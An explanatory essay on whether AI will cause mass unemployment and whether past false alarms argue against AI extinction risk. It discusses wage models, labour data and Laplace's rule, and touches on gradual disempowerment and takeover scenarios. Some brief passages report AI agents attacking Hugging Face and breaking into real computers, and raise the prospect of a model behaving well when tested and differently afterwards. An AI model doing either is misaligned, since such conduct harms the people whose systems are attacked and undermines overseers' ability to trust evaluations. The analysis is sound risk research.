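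A reader objected that Drum had assumed his conclusion. The reader had a point, because mass unemployment follows easily from AI that beats people at everything, but people disagree about whether anyone will build such an AI. Rattner's argument also has a gap, because more spending creates jobs only if people are the cheapest way to do the extra work.

New kinds of work don't necessarily go to people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs mostly recombine small tasks people already did. Its example is prompt engineering, the job of writing good instructions for an AI system. The job involves deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result, judging it and trying again, all of which people did long before language models existed. An AI that could do each of these tasks could take the new job as soon as it appeared. This is plausible for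 office work, but less so for jobs that depend on a customer's trust in a particular person.

AI could also break the historical pattern without being able to do every job in advance, if it learned new jobs quickly enough. Suppose a new occupation takes people two years to learn. If machines need 20 years to learn it, someone who starts training at once can expect 18 years of work. If machines need three years, that person gets one year of work, and if they need two, none. Each person also has to learn the occupation separately, while a company that has trained one model can run thousands of copies.

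### The comparison with horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, whose role in farming shrank and then disappeared after tractors arrived. The comparison is better than it may sound, because the history of horses' work once looked reassuring too. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee recount that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways were spreading, but horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the stations. By 1960 only about 3 million were left, so an observer in 1900 who concluded that new machines always create more work for horses would have been wrong.

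After tractors arrived, a horse could pull as much as before, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its food and stable.

One reply to Leontief is that people are far more versatile than horses. That was a good answer for the tractor and the power loom, but it is a weak one for a technology whose developers aim to make it as versatile as people. A better reply, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee also give, is that people, unlike horses, can own machines and elect governments that tax the companies making them. People could then live well even if their labour became nearly worthless, provided they received enough of what the machines produced. But anyone who gives this reply concedes Leontief's point about work. People's welfare would also depend on who owned the machines and on whether people without jobs kept their political power.

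### What comparative advantage protects

Economists often answer the fear of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 10 reports or give 2 lessons in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or give 1 lesson. If the person spends an hour teaching instead of writing, they produce 1 less report and 1 more lesson. The AI can then move half an hour from teaching to writing, which produces 1 less lesson and 5 more reports. Together they produce as many lessons as before and 4 more reports, so it makes sense to give the person some work.

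However, the principle doesn't determine how well the work pays. If an hour of AI costs $1 and does what takes a person ten hours, nobody has a reason to pay that person more than $0.10 an hour for the task. In general, the most a person can earn at a task is what it would cost to have AI do the same amount of it.

| Task | AI's output per hour | Person's output per hour | Highest hourly wage if an AI hour costs $1 | Highest hourly wage if an AI hour costs $200 |
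|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 10 | 1 | $0.10 | $20 |
| Giving lessons | 2 | 1 | $0.50 | $100 |

The person should teach in both cases, but could live on the wage only in the second. Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but tractors still replaced them.

If chips were scarce and companies had very profitable uses for them, an hour of AI could cost $200 even if the electricity and the wear on the chips cost only $1. If a drug company would pay $200 for that hour, a school would have to pay $200 as well, and a human teacher at $50 an hour would be cheaper. Scarce computing power can therefore keep wages high even when AI is better at every task.

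In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), which models an economy with AGI, the economist Pascual Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. By those figures, all the world's computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which suggests that computing power is very scarce. But the comparison is crude, since a machine does not need to imitate a whole brain to fill in a tax form. High prices also give companies a reason to build more chips and to find methods that use fewer of them. Scarcity protects wages only while demand for AI stays ahead of supply.

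Trading with people would also take up some of an AI's time. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss Restrepo's model in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* They recall the common comparison that people would be to AGI what ants are to people. On the optimistic view, AGI would still trade with people, because its time would always have other uses. But suppose an hour of somebody's work saves six minutes of AI time, and the AI needs six minutes to explain the job and check the result. The work then saves no AI time overall, so nobody would pay for it.

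### How wages could fall before machines do everything

Korinek and Suh built a mathematical model of the path to AGI. They divide all work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task that needs up to a certain amount, and this amount rises over time. On these tasks, one unit of machinery does as much as one unit of labour. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

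In their numerical example, machines can do about 61 percent of tasks at the start, and there are 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour. People therefore supply 1 of every 5.6 units of effort, or about 18 percent. As long as more than 18 percent of tasks still need people, labour is scarce and well paid. Once that share falls below 18 percent, some people have to compete with machines for work. Because all workers in the basic model are interchangeable, everybody's wage then falls to what a unit of machinery earns.

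In their formula, wages fall steeply if the stock of machinery doesn't grow. The wage is 1.40 at the starting point, 1.17 when machines can do 70 percent of tasks, 0.62 at 80 percent and 0.50 at 82 percent. At 82 percent, workers would have lost nearly two thirds of their wages even though almost a fifth of tasks still needed a person. So keeping an advantage in some work protects people's wages only if there is enough of that work for everyone who wants it.

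With more machinery, more tasks can be automated before wages collapse. If the stock doubled to 9.2 units, people would supply only about 10 percent of the effort, and wages would not collapse until machines could do 90 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment, and they simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
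|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | They rise indefinitely, roughly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

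Output grows by about 2 percent a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18 percent a year in the two AGI scenarios, where workers become poor even as the economy booms. The first scenario looks like the history that Rattner and Neil deGrasse Tyson cite, but it comes from the same equations as the others. The scenarios differ in how fast machines learn tasks and whether some tasks always remain beyond them, and past wage growth is not enough to determine either.

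These results are illustrations, not forecasts, because Korinek and Suh chose the speed of automation. Some of their other versions have better results for workers. If AI also speeds up invention, wages gain too. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. But if a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, limits the economy, wages eventually fall even in the business-as-usual scenario. In their example, wages peak after about 10 years.

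Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work if it gets enough computing power, and that the supply of that power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to grow, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

In this model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, so wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. As a rough illustration, suppose that replacing each of 8 billion people would take 10^16 operations per second, or 8 × 10^25 in total. If computers in the economy provided 10^27 operations per second,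 workers could receive at most about 7 percent of income. If they provided 10^30, workers could receive less than 0.01 percent.

Yet Restrepo also finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much. His result differs from the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models start from different economies. The economy before AGI in Restrepo's proof has no computing power or machinery, so the proof does not guarantee that workers would keep modern wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines have already raised wages well above what people could earn without them, and full automation removes that gain. People who moved to a zone without AI would need tractors, energy and land, and would have to outbid the AI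 economy for them. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if other scarce resources matter, although he expects AI to make those more plentiful too.

He also describes two ways of getting there. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move. If it is plentiful, each new AI method takes over an occupation as soon as it works, and the wages of the people in it can drop suddenly. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

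### The labour market in 2025 and 2026

So far there is no sign of a collapse in employment. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks whether Americans are leaving occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the lab's researchers report that the mix of occupations changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than when computers and the internet arrived, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT. They warn that their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

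AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up and splits them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

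Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The drop among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than help with them. This is roughly what one would expect if AI could do a beginner's work but not yet an experienced worker's.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They also find no widespread loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6 percent across their whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

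*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young people. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster.

But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Recent graduates had not fallen significantly behind older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job did not change the result. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who can't get a junior programming job and becomes a restaurant manager instead lowers the number of young programmers without adding to unemployment.

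A larger estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic may explain part of the gap. The figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, so it is a poor measure of AI's effect.

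Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, reports that American firms that spent heavily on AI employed about 10 percent more people two years later, and 12 percent more at entry level. The data cover more than 21,000 firms and come from Ramp, a financial technology company where Kharazian works. They don't fully support the title, because firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than others, and a firm can grow by taking customers from a competitor that then cuts jobs.

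Programmers are a useful test, because AI is particularly good at their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not later undo a larger share of them. In another 2026 study, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

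These two results fit the idea that tasks are complements. When writing code becomes easy, the remaining steps, such as deciding what to build and finding customers, limit output. People who are good at those steps become more valuable for as long as AI cannot do them. This may be why large advances in AI have had small effects on employment. It is also why small effects now are weak evidence about what happens when AI can do the remaining steps too.

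### Retraining the workers most exposed to AI

American retraining programmes have had disappointing results for displaced workers in the past. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied how well such programmes work for people from occupations that AI could affect. They matched people who took federally funded courses between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who only got help with their job search. After training, people from the more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches, which is close to 15 percent of what participants had typically earned before.

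People who trained for work highly exposed to AI gained 29 percent less than those who trained for other work. Hyman and colleagues also estimated that in 25 to 40 percent of occupations, workers who moved to more AI-intensive jobs tended to get higher pay. In a revised version with data up to 2024, they found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022 to 2024, mainly because people moved into less exposed occupations.

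This is the most encouraging evidence on retraining in the debate, but it has limits. The study includes only people who had earnings in every quarter it examined, before and after the course, so it leaves out anyone who trained and then failed to find steady work. The training was not randomly assigned, and in randomised trials the offer of such courses has produced much smaller gains. The gains in the study were also largest when employers were short of staff. If AI displaced millions of people at once, employers would have plenty of applicants, and the occupations less exposed to AI would fill up.

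Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are more pessimistic about the same federal programme. They examined about 23 million records from 2017 onwards and found that the programme rarely moved people into work harder to automate. Among participants with adequate records, 27 percent went back to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Only about 5 percent of all participants received any retraining. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes were associated with the best results, and older participants did worse.

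Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine jobs were, which was the right way to judge their exposure to earlier kinds of automation. They point out that someone who moves to less routine work may become more exposed to AI. This happens, for example, when a filing clerk retrains as a junior analyst. Retraining works best when people know which jobs will last, and AI makes that harder to predict.

Employers may be better than governments at retraining workers because they know what work they need done. The Harvard Gazette (2025) cites a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which many firms that adopted AI were retraining their staff instead of laying them off. But employers have no reason to retrain someone whose work they no longer need.

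### Why work might last

The economist Guy Berger writes in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026) that he is reasonably confident AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, though he expects painful changes and lower wages for some workers. He thinks the process will take years and probably decades, with particular occupations changing rapidly at irregular intervals. That would leave most young people time to choose another career, as young people did when farming declined.

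Slow adoption supports him. In the Brookings article, the Yale researchers say that privacy, legal liability and the effort of reorganising businesses all slow the adoption of AI. They add that radiologists are busier and better paid than ever, even though AI can outperform doctors at radiology. They think this fits the view of AI as a normal technology better than it fits forecasts of a sudden takeoff. Physical work may last longer still. One of Drum's readers said that a janitor has to climb stairs and work in rooms where the furniture moves from day to day, and that paying someone $35,000 a year is far cheaper than building a robot that could do the job.

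Berger also asks what the extra output would be for if AI made an economy several times richer, since somebody has to want what it produces. People with more money may spend much of it on the services of other people, and this is the best reason to expect human work to survive even very capable AI. When customers want a nurse or musician because the person is human, AI can't replace what they are paying for, so it puts no ceiling on wages.

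Restrepo doubts that such preferences would hold. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether people would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most would probably choose the better doctor. But people still pay to watch humans play chess, long after computers became far stronger, though only a few stars make a good living from playing. A desire for human company seems likely to preserve some jobs, but nobody knows whether it could provide work for most of the workforce.

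The optimists are right about the present and may be right about the next decade or two. Their case is weakest for AI that learns new work as fast as people do, because no earlier machine could do that and slow adoption would only delay its effects.

### Full employment would not make AI safe

The fear of losing jobs and the fear of losing control are separate, although people often answer one with arguments about the other. A misaligned system could do great harm even if everybody had a job. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when payroll data showed no widespread job losses. AI could also take every job while doing exactly what its owners asked. Even if displaced workers have always found new jobs, that does not show whether an AI system would accept correction or let people switch it off. Employment figures also measure how widely businesses use AI, not how capable the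 best systems are.

One argument, however, connects work with control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so people can put pressure on them by striking, resigning or refusing orders.

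If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes each organisation to use it. A company that keeps human managers loses to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human analysts may fear falling behind its rivals. Each step may be sensible on its own, but together they remove institutions' reasons to care what people want. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose influence in others. For example, companies that depend little on people can spend their wealth on changing laws in ways that make people matter still less. Eventually, people might be unable to reverse the process, and might even lose the resources they need to live.

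A fall in wages as a share of national income could greatly reduce the tax revenue governments get from workers. Suppose a government taxes wages at 25 percent, and wages make up 66 percent of national income, as they do at the start of Korinek and Suh's example. The tax brings in 16.5 percent of national income. If wages fell to 5 percent of national income, the same tax would bring in 1.25 percent. The government could tax the owners of AI instead, but it would then depend on them rather than on its workers.

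Restrepo similarly ends his paper by arguing that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs, partly because workers have more bargaining power when employers compete for them. Cash payments can replace wages, but they don't give recipients the power to strike.

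One objection is that many people have political power without working. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. Shareholders control companies they have never worked for. If laws and property rights survive, people could live on income from AI and still run their countries. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

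This objection is strong for established democracies, but it assumes that the law will continue to bind the powerful. Laws depend on police officers, judges and soldiers who enforce them and can refuse illegal orders. If AI did most of that work, a few thousand people refusing would no longer stop a ruler. Pensioners are also a minority in societies that still need workers, so their influence doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

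Oil states offer a partial test, since their governments can live on revenue that requires few workers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine draw this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Some oil-rich governments are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway has remained a democracy and saves its oil money in a public fund. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that decline is not inevitable, contrary to more pessimistic versions of the argument, and that countries could protect themselves if they acted before people lost their economic importance. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, though, so they are a mild version of the case Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

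Another objection is that AI that does what its users want could help them notice the problem. Everyone could have an AI adviser that reads draft laws, explains whose interests they serve and helps to organise opposition. This would help, but advice does not solve a problem of competition. A company's adviser might explain that replacing staff would harm society if every company did it, but that the company would go bankrupt if it alone refused. People with more money could also afford more and better advisers.

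If AI systems stay obedient, somebody still gives them orders. The likely result would be rule by the small group that owned or commanded the AI, not the end of all human control. That could be terrible for everyone else and, if permanent, would fit the broad definition of an existential risk. But it gives little reason to expect extinction, since the rulers would be human and would need a world that people can live in. Anyone who argues that such rule would lead to extinction has to assume that the rulers eventually lose control of their machines too, and whether that would happen is the older dispute about misalignment.

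## What earlier false alarms say about extinction

People also answer the fear of extinction by pointing out that preachers have announced the end of the world for thousands of years and newspapers have greeted one new machine after another with alarm, yet humanity is still here. The Pessimists Archive, a website about old technology scares, calls looking back at such fears "the best antidote to fear of the new". In a November 2023 post, reproduced in Upcarta's *Archive of historical technological pessimism*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng recommended the site for its clippings on electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio, and wondered whether it would one day feature statements about AI and extinction.

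A stronger version of the argument adds that engineers have made dangerous machines safe by learning from their failures. Yann LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930, before turbojets existed, how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers later made turbojets "incredibly reliable and safe", as TechSpot quotes him. If predictions of doom have a terrible record and engineers have a good one, it seems reasonable to expect AI to turn out as earlier technologies did.

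### How good the list of false alarms is

The Pessimists Archive collects fears that look silly now, and is supported by organisations that want to defend technological progress. It can't show how often fears come true, because it doesn't look for those that did. Most of the old fears were also about much smaller harms than extinction. The examples in Axios' *We've always been afraid of technology* (2017) include a murder that people blamed on radio in 1927, and Iranian officials who worried in 1996 that the internet would brainwash children.

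The closest precedents are earlier alarms about thinking machines. In *AI Risk Again*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) counts a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since the 1930s. Each time, people saw impressive new machines and wrongly predicted that all human work would soon disappear. But Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes Norbert Wiener, who warned in the 1950s and 1960s that thinking machines could destroy humanity. His warning has not been refuted, because no one has yet built the kind of machine he feared.

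Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, gathered 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless, and compared each with later scientific reviews. Only four proved to be false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unclear. Acid rain, for example, was among the 88 cases, although an American research programme had found that it damaged mountain forests.

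Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They counted a case only if a government had acted on the alarm and later evidence gave high confidence that there was no danger. This excludes the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, which was a false alarm. Their study shows that lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare.

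If people raise the alarm about everything, an alarm is poor evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety either. Someone who forecasts rain every day doesn't help you judge whether tomorrow will be wet or dry.

### Laplace's rule

The argument from history can be put in numbers using a method that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed in the eighteenth century. It estimates the chance of an event that has not happened in any of *n* earlier cases. Assuming no prior knowledge, Laplace treated every chance *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Each case that passes without the event makes a high *p* less plausible, because a case passes safely with probability 1 − *p*. After *n* safe cases, each value of *p* has a weight of (1 − *p*)^n, and the weighted average of *p*, which is Laplace's estimate, is 1/(*n* + 2).

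Someone might count ten industrial upheavals, such as steam power, electricity and computers. None of them ended humanity, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/12 chance, or about 8 percent, that the next one will. Someone who counts a thousand inventions instead gets 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. The two people agree about what happened, but they use different reference classes, the groups of past cases from which they predict the next one.

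If the event has happened *s* times, the rule becomes (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so it also works for classes that include extinctions.

| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Vertebrate species since 1900 | about 29,400 | about 543 | 1.9% |
| Industrial upheavals | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Technologies that might be able to kill everyone (nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
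| Superintelligent machines | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last figure comes entirely from Laplace's starting assumption, which also gives the first bicycle a 50 percent chance of ending the world. With only a few cases, this assumption still dominates the result. After ten upheavals without a disaster, it gives a risk of 8 percent, while someone who starts as if they had already seen one disaster in a hundred cases gets 1/110, or 0.9 percent. Ten cases are also too few to rule out a large danger. Even if each upheaval had carried a 26 percent chance of ending humanity, people would have survived all ten about one time in twenty.

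### Choosing the cases

Past inventions are useful evidence about a new one only if they share whatever makes the new one dangerous. Risk researchers fear an AI that would pursue its own aims and resist correction, and bicycles and radios have almost nothing in common with that. Even a long record of harmless inventions like these is therefore weak evidence about whether such an AI would be safe.

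Nuclear weapons come closer to the destructive power people fear from AI. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight. Another team expects much less smoke, and the review considers direct extinction unlikely. Applying Laplace's rule to the 81 years since 1945 without extinction would give a chance of about 1.2 percent a year, which is far too high if these weapons can't kill everyone. Nuclear weapons also differ from the AI people fear because someone has to launch them.

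Engineered pathogens also resemble the feared AI in that they can copy themselves and spread after people lose control of them. Expert estimates of the risk differ widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one paper that calls the likelihood of human extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", and Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for a catastrophe of this kind in the coming century. The technology is still too young to have a complete record of false alarms to count.

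People who worry about superintelligence often prefer to compare humans with species that met a more capable one. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900. The natural rate would be about six in a century among the 29,400 species the study evaluated. Humans have done great harm to other animals, mostly without meaning to, yet about 98 percent of these species still exist. The other human species, such as the Neanderthals, fared much worse. All of them are extinct, although researchers disagree about how far *Homo sapiens* was to blame.

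The comparison with displaced species includes the difference in ability that the other reference classes leave out. But people build AI systems, choose how to train them and can test them before using them, while no displaced species had such control over what displaced it. No reference class fits AI well, so Laplace's rule can't settle the matter for either side.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

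A common reply to the argument from history is that people can only look back on a past that humanity survived, however dangerous that past was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops this point for natural disasters such as giant volcanic eruptions.

In their example, such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like this, 500 would have no eruption and 50 would have one that people survive. That leaves 550 planets with people to study the rocks, and only 50 of those, or 9 percent, would have traces of an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, none of the planets with people left would have traces of one, however likely eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates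 based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that survival is evidence that the danger was low. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where each century brings a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where the chance is 50 percent. After ten centuries, about 990 of the safe planets still have inhabitants, but only about one of the dangerous ones does. No survivor's planet has had such a catastrophe, and nearly all survivors live on safe planets. Someone who knows only that their planet has never had one should therefore think it is probably safe.

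Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a distance and, unlike an Earthling, could have lived to see life on Earth end. But the Martian and the Earthling know the same facts about what happened on Earth, so they should reach the same estimate. One step of the full argument concerns how to reason about chances when the outcome also changes the number of observers, and Thomas expects that step to be controversial.

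Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reach a similar practical result even though they take the bias seriously. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping it out each year, the chance of lasting so long would be less than one in a million. In most of their models, the bias changes this estimate little. In a very dangerous world, the few species that survived long enough to do science would usually have developed it quickly, so their histories would be short. The bias becomes severe only if intelligent observers always need a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall find implausible.

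The better reply to people who find the past reassuring is that it contains nothing like superintelligence. The reply that "we wouldn't be here to notice" is weak. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that "no similar guarantee" exists for risks our ancestors did not face. Surviving for two hundred thousand years is good evidence about the risk of extinction by asteroid, but it is no evidence about the risk from a machine that nobody has built.

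### Learning from crashes

One advantage of LeCun's argument is that it doesn't depend on counting earlier false alarms. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without a test, and hoped that it didn't blow up. Airliners took decades of careful engineering to become very safe. Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on aircraft safety systems at Stanford University (2025), also credits gradual improvements through both testing and risk-taking, and calls 30,000 feet up in a metal tube one of the safest places to be.

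TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. Those deaths were terrible, but plenty of people were still alive to study the crashes. Suppose each new model of some machine has a 10 percent chance of failing badly. Over ten models, the chance of at least one bad failure is about 65 percent. With airliners, engineers find the cause and make the next model safer. If a bad failure means extinction or a permanent loss of control, there is about a 65 percent chance that nobody will be able to correct the mistake in a later model.

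LeCun's defenders can answer that small failures usually come before big ones. This has been true of AI so far. After Claude misbehaved on real websites, for example, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Trial and error can keep working as long as failures do limited damage, people notice them, and the lessons also apply to the next system.

The last condition is the most doubtful. METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models of July 2026 rested mainly on their limited capability, and a good safety record that depends on limited capability is weak evidence about a stronger system. A capable system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well then but differently afterwards, so engineers could draw the wrong conclusion from a successful test.

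LeCun proposes to build AI so that it cannot produce any output that violates certain guardrails, and thinks that designing these is somewhat like designing laws for people. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because legislators usually discover loopholes when somebody uses them, and then amend the law. This is trial and error again, and it requires that legislators still have the power to change the law after a loophole has been used.

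### Hanson's case for gradual change

Hanson gives the most detailed reasons to expect failures that people could survive and correct. Most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy. He expects AI to make the economy grow much faster within the next few centuries, but through a transition lasting about a decade, with many competing organisations and none of them dominant. An AI that turned on its owners would then be like a military coup or a manager who steals from a firm, which harms those involved but seldom threatens the rest of the world. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he adds that companies have good reason to test their systems, since they and their customers bear most of the harm from mistakes. Where outsiders could suffer more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

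Hanson says a sudden takeover would require one small project to find an extraordinarily powerful innovation and keep everybody else from using it. The system would need to be far smarter in nearly every important area, manage its own enormous growth, and have plans of its own. It would also have to abandon the good behaviour it had shown in tests, without anyone noticing in time to stop it. He accepts that this is logically possible but finds it wildly unlike anything in history.

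His list fairly summarizes what a sudden takeover would require, and some evidence from 2026 supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, so at least these two rivals are close together. Other evidence counts against him. He wrote that the chatbots of 2023 were especially unlike self-improving agents, but companies now sell agents and use AI to speed up AI research. People also took about seven months to discover one of Claude's break-ins, so ordinary testing looks less dependable than he assumed. A takeover would not need a single small project if many copies of similar systems failed in the same way.

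Hanson's decade is a rough guess, because he extrapolates from only three earlier transitions: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Liability would not help much against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue it after an extinction.

Hanson also argued that work on controlling AI is most useful once there are real systems to study, since someone in 1500 could have done little to prepare for the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. That was reasonable when there was little to study, but by late 2026 AI agents had broken into real computers, so by his reasoning, much more work on control is now justified.

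Even if Hanson is right, people might not stay in charge. He writes in Quillette that AIs might gradually come to own more of the world's wealth, and that humans might live comfortably without being central to running civilisation. He finds this more acceptable than most people probably would. His argument therefore answers the fear of extinction better than the fear of losing control.

### Acting before the disaster

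When people heed a warning and prevent the predicted disaster, the warning can later look like a false alarm. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. The layer is now slowly recovering. In other cases, such as lead in petrol, people ignored good warnings for decades. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes that case, and most of the dangers it covers were pointed out early but governments did little about them.

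Worry about a danger can also lead people to measure it and find that it is small. Astronomers have now tracked about 95 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that one will hit the Earth in the coming century. Nobody can yet measure the danger from AI in this way.

Precautions can also do harm. Hansen and Tickner note that the American response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths and took resources away from dealing with other health risks. Hanson complains that rules inspired by nightmare scenarios have kept nuclear power from achieving most of its potential for seventy years, and he fears that the same could happen to AI.

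The most relevant precedent may be mirror bacteria, organisms that scientists could one day build from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, even though no accident had happened. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that such bacteria would probably get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and could spread without natural predators. The biologists' advice was much easier to follow than a call to stop developing AI, because nobody had built a mirror bacterium yet and no company's income depended on one.

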